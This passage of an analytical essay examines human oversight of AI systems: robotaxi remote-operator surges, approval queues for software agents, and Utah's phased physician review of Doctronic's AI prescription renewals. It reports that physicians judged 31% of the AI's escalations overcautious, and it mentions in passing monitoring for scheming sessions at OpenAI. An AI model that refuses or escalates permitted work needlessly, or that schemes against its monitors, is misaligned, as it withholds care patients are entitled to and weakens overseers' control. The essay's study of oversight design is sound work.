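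If some requests have to wait, staff can first answer requests about the most dangerous situations. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) has a fleet manager rank the requests and forward those about driving to remote operators. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes software that uses compact messages from the fleet to identify which cars are likely to need an operator. Ranking doesn't reduce the total work, so every car that moves up the queue makes others wait longer.

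It also depends on information the car may not have. A car blocking an ambulance may send the same question about a dark light as a car on an empty street. In December, the people who knew about the ambulance were trying to reach Waymo by phone. Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free particular cars first. That is hard if each request goes to a different assistant who sees only one car.

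The most expensive solution is to keep enough staff on duty for the worst evening. Having 151 people on duty at all times instead of 35 would require about 490 more full-time employees, nearly all of them idle until the next blackout. On-call staff cost less but take time to start work, and in December Waymo suspended its service less than an hour after the first surge.

*Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at roadworks, found that one operator could handle requests from several cars at once, up to a limit. The researchers think this limit depends largely on how long cars can go without attention and how many missed requests are acceptable. But they tested alert, rested people, and a blackout could last a whole shift.

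Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. This reduces the number of questions as well as adding people to answer them, but it also means fewer rides. The company has to cut the number of available cars early, because a car already stuck at a junction can't simply leave the road.

A default with a deadline seems the most important of these measures because it works even if nobody notices the surge or the connection fails. The others depend on company staff recognising the problem and reaching the cars in time.

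### Agents that can afford to wait

Software agents can also all become unsure at once. Suppose a cloud service fails overnight and 2,000 agents ask whether to retry a task or switch to a backup. Five people, each answering one question a minute, would need 6 hours and 40 minutes to answer them all. That delay would be disastrous for cars in traffic, but for agents preparing weekly reports it would only make some reports late.

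If no one answers in time, the safe default for a software agent is usually to leave the action undone, save its work and carry on with something else. Approving the action automatically would defeat the purpose of asking. Stopping halfway through an operation can still cause problems. An agent that pauses while moving a database, for example, may leave other people locked out of records they need, so it should ask before the first step that is hard to leave unfinished. For an agent defending a network against a break-in, even a few minutes' delay may be too long.

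Giving one answer to many requests works particularly well for software agents, because a program can check whether the command, the target and the error message are the same. The 2,000 questions about the failed service might then need only one decision. Requests to delete old files are much less suited to this, even if they look alike, because the files may belong to different people and one careless approval could destroy all of them.

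Requests from software agents should also be ranked, both by the danger of the action and by the harm a delay could cause. A routine security fix may be more urgent than a risky deletion that can safely wait overnight. Because most requests can wait until morning, an operator of software agents needs fewer spare staff than a robotaxi company. The operator should still group requests or spread them out to limit approval fatigue.

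## Prescription renewals in Utah: checking less as evidence builds up

Most prescription renewals can wait a few hours, which gives a doctor time to check an AI system's decision before the patient gets the medicine. In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions. Under the plan, doctors check every renewal at first and only a sample later. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that a renewal costs $4. The patient proves their identity, photographs an old label or pill bottle, and answers a chatbot's questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines.

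### What the agreement allows

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The system may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it and it is on a list of 192 drugs. The system may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them.

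The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, says the list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is doubtful because the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that Nonalgorithmic says needs blood tests to be used safely, and the memorandum proposes requiring laboratory results for several listed drugs.

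The system must escalate a case to a physician if it falls outside clinical guidelines, is too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the medicine. It must also escalate if a pharmacy database shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but doesn't say what they are.

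Physicians then review the system's decisions in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase One is therefore a gate, and the later phases are spot checks with sampling rates of 100% and then 5–10%.

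Press reports describe a stricter first phase than the agreement does. According to Fortune (2026), doctors review the first 250 renewals in each medication category. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) presents this as Doctronic's own requirement and credits the report to Politico. The agreement and the commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) both give the figure as 250 patients in total. The company may have set itself a stricter rule. The agreement lists nine drug classes, so 250 renewals in each would mean 2,250 reviews.

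### What 250 clean reviews prove

A run of clean reviews limits the error rate in the same way that five months without a top-level alert limited the number of scheming sessions at OpenAI. If each renewal has a chance $p$ of containing an error that the reviewer would spot, $n$ independent reviews find nothing with probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

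| Clean reviews | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 98% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 88% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

A Phase One with no errors would rule out a system that makes a mistake in one of every 50 renewals. It would provide almost no evidence about a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, because a system with that fault would pass 98% of the time. Ruling out such a rare harm would take about 30,000 reviews with no errors, or 2,500 hours of physicians' time at five minutes per review.

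Utah is far below that number. One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year, but the system received only 2,317 requests from January to September, according to state data that Nonalgorithmic cites from the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the broadcaster KUER. At that pace, physicians would take nearly ten years to complete 30,000 reviews if they reviewed every request, and nearly a century if they reviewed 10%. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

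The bound is also weaker for any single drug class. If 10 of the first 250 patients take blood thinners and all 10 reviews are clean, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, but it is imprecise with so few cases.) This is a good reason to count reviews by drug class, as the press reports describe.

Keeping dangerous drugs off the list probably prevents more rare harms than any practical number of reviews would. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it proposed asking patients about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned procedures before each renewal. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician.

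A review that finds no errors also proves less when the reviewer has the same incomplete information as the system. In the pilot, physicians judge whether a renewal is appropriate from what the AI has gathered. If a patient's kidney function has worsened but neither the AI nor the physician has the blood test showing it, both may approve the renewal. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who made the same point about escalation in JAMA Internal Medicine: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

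### Results so far

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before renewing the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

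Doctronic publicly reports a 97% agreement rate. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, this figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians accepted it. The second physician reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it.

Utah attributes these objections to ordinary disagreement between doctors. The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. But if each physician had objected to a random 9% of renewals, both would have objected to fewer than 1%. Both objected to 3%, so some of those renewals were probably doubtful, unless the first physician's objection swayed the second.

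In the data to September, both physicians disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals with safety concerns. The AI had completed fewer than 600 requests. If the 13 came from 600 reviewed renewals, the rate is 2.2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.2% to 3.7%. The concerns may have been mild. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the disagreements reported until then as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower.

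Doctronic also reports no adverse events, but this is weak evidence of how the system would perform without a physician. The pilot was still in Phase One after about seven months, so a physician could stop a bad renewal before anyone took the medicine. The agreement requires Doctronic to report only harms "of which Participant becomes aware", and it might not learn that a patient started bleeding if the patient went to a hospital that had never heard of Doctronic.

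It is unclear what happened to most of the requests. A 72% renewal recommendation rate across all 2,317 would be about 1,670, nearly three times the number the system completed. The percentages may exclude requests that ended early, for example because the patient failed the identity check or the drug wasn't on the list. An Axios reporter who tried to renew a normally eligible prescription was refused and sent to a video call. The reported results also aren't broken down by drug, so outsiders can't tell whether the 13 cases involved blood thinners or vitamins. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to check the data.

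### Objections and replies

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on 20 April calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it began. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who go without it may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The American College of Physicians (2026) urged strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians in a June letter to the board.

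The state refused a day after the board's letter. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care, and that officials could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told News From The States that the company was following the process as designed.

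The state's reply is convincing about patients in April 2026, but it doesn't address the board's main objection, which is to renewals that no physician has assessed. Those renewals begin in Phase Two.

The May memorandum has the same weakness. It considers requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record, and concedes that such records matter most for long-term illness. It recommends only encouraging patients to share them, partly because many pharmacists and online doctors already renew prescriptions with no better information, and because a strict rule would shut out some patients who have no regular doctor. These arguments are reasonable, but the memorandum also relies on physicians reviewing every renewal, and that protection ends with Phase One.

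Critics have had some effect. The state has removed the heart-rhythm drug and set up a working group with the board, and it says it has improved the requirements on health records.

### When checking should increase again

Factories have rules for increasing inspection as well as reducing it. In *acceptance sampling*, an inspector checks a random sample from each batch and rejects the whole batch if the sample contains too many defects. The international standard ISO 2859-1, which descends from a US military standard, has three levels of inspection. For a batch of 1,000 items, a typical plan is:

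| Inspection | Items checked | Defects allowed | Chance of accepting a batch with 1% defects | Chance with 4% defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 32 | 1 | 96% | 63% |
| Normal | 80 | 2 | 95% | 37% |
| Tightened | 80 | 1 | 81% | 17% |

Inspection starts at the normal level. It tightens if two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, and returns to normal after five passes in a row. Reduced inspection requires a longer run of good batches (ten in the older military standard), steady production and the approval of whoever is responsible. A single failed batch or an interruption in production ends reduced inspection. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, the inspector stops accepting batches until the supplier fixes the process.

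Utah's agreement describes only reductions in review. It lists what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score that the system must reach to enter the next phase and no result that would bring back full review. The state can impose new safeguards at any time, but officials would have to decide case by case whether three bad renewals, for example, were bad luck or a sign that the system was getting worse.

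A fixed rule would make that easier. Suppose an AI system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check a random 10%. They would find an average of one bad renewal a month if 0.1% of renewals are bad, and ten if the rate rises to 1%. A rule that restores full review after four or more bad renewals in a month would catch that rise within the month 99% of the time. If the rate stayed at 0.1%, the rule would give a false alarm in about one month in 50. Physicians could also go back to full review for only one drug class.

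The rule works only if physicians check enough renewals. At the pilot's pace of about 257 requests a month, checking 5–10% means 13 to 26 checks. If 1% of renewals were bad, physicians would have only a 12% to 23% chance of finding at least one in a month's checks. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of checks rather than the percentage, so a plan for a small service should set a minimum number.

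### After a model update

New machinery in a factory is a reason to end reduced inspection, and so is an update to an AI agent's underlying model. Earlier checks that found no problems with the old version are evidence about the new one only as far as the two behave alike.

Suppose an agent has passed 1,250 checks when its operator replaces the model. One rough method is to count each old check as a fraction of a new one. If the fraction is a fifth, the 1,250 checks count as 250, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.24% back to 1.2%. The fraction is a guess, and it should be smaller when the change to the model is bigger.

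If there is a 5% chance that the update has raised the error rate from almost zero to 1%, 250 clean checks on the new model reduce that chance to about 0.4%. Checks on the old model, however many, can't reduce it.

The operator can avoid some of this work by running the new model on the 1,250 recorded cases. If it decides differently in 40 of them, people can review those 40 in a little over three hours, compared with 104 hours for all 1,250. But this can't test how the new model gathers information. The old transcripts contain patients' answers about bleeding even if the new model would no longer ask about it, so the operator must also check new conversations.

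The Utah agreement provides for using clinical outcomes to train the AI, and Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it escalated needlessly. Physicians judged that about 9% of all cases were escalated needlessly and about 19% were escalated with good reason. If tuning also led the system to approve one in ten of the justified escalations, it would wrongly approve about 2 more cases in every 100. The 91% agreement rate was measured before any such change.

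The agreement does not require full review to restart after a model update. In a commentary described by TechTarget, Stanford health-law scholar Michelle Mello warned that companies may be able to change an AI tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. The state's slides list oversight throughout a model's life, including checks for drift in its behaviour, among the long-term ideas the state wants the board to help evaluate. If Doctronic updated its model during Phase Three, the planned 5–10% sample would take 10 to 19 months to provide 250 checks of the new version at the pilot's current volume.
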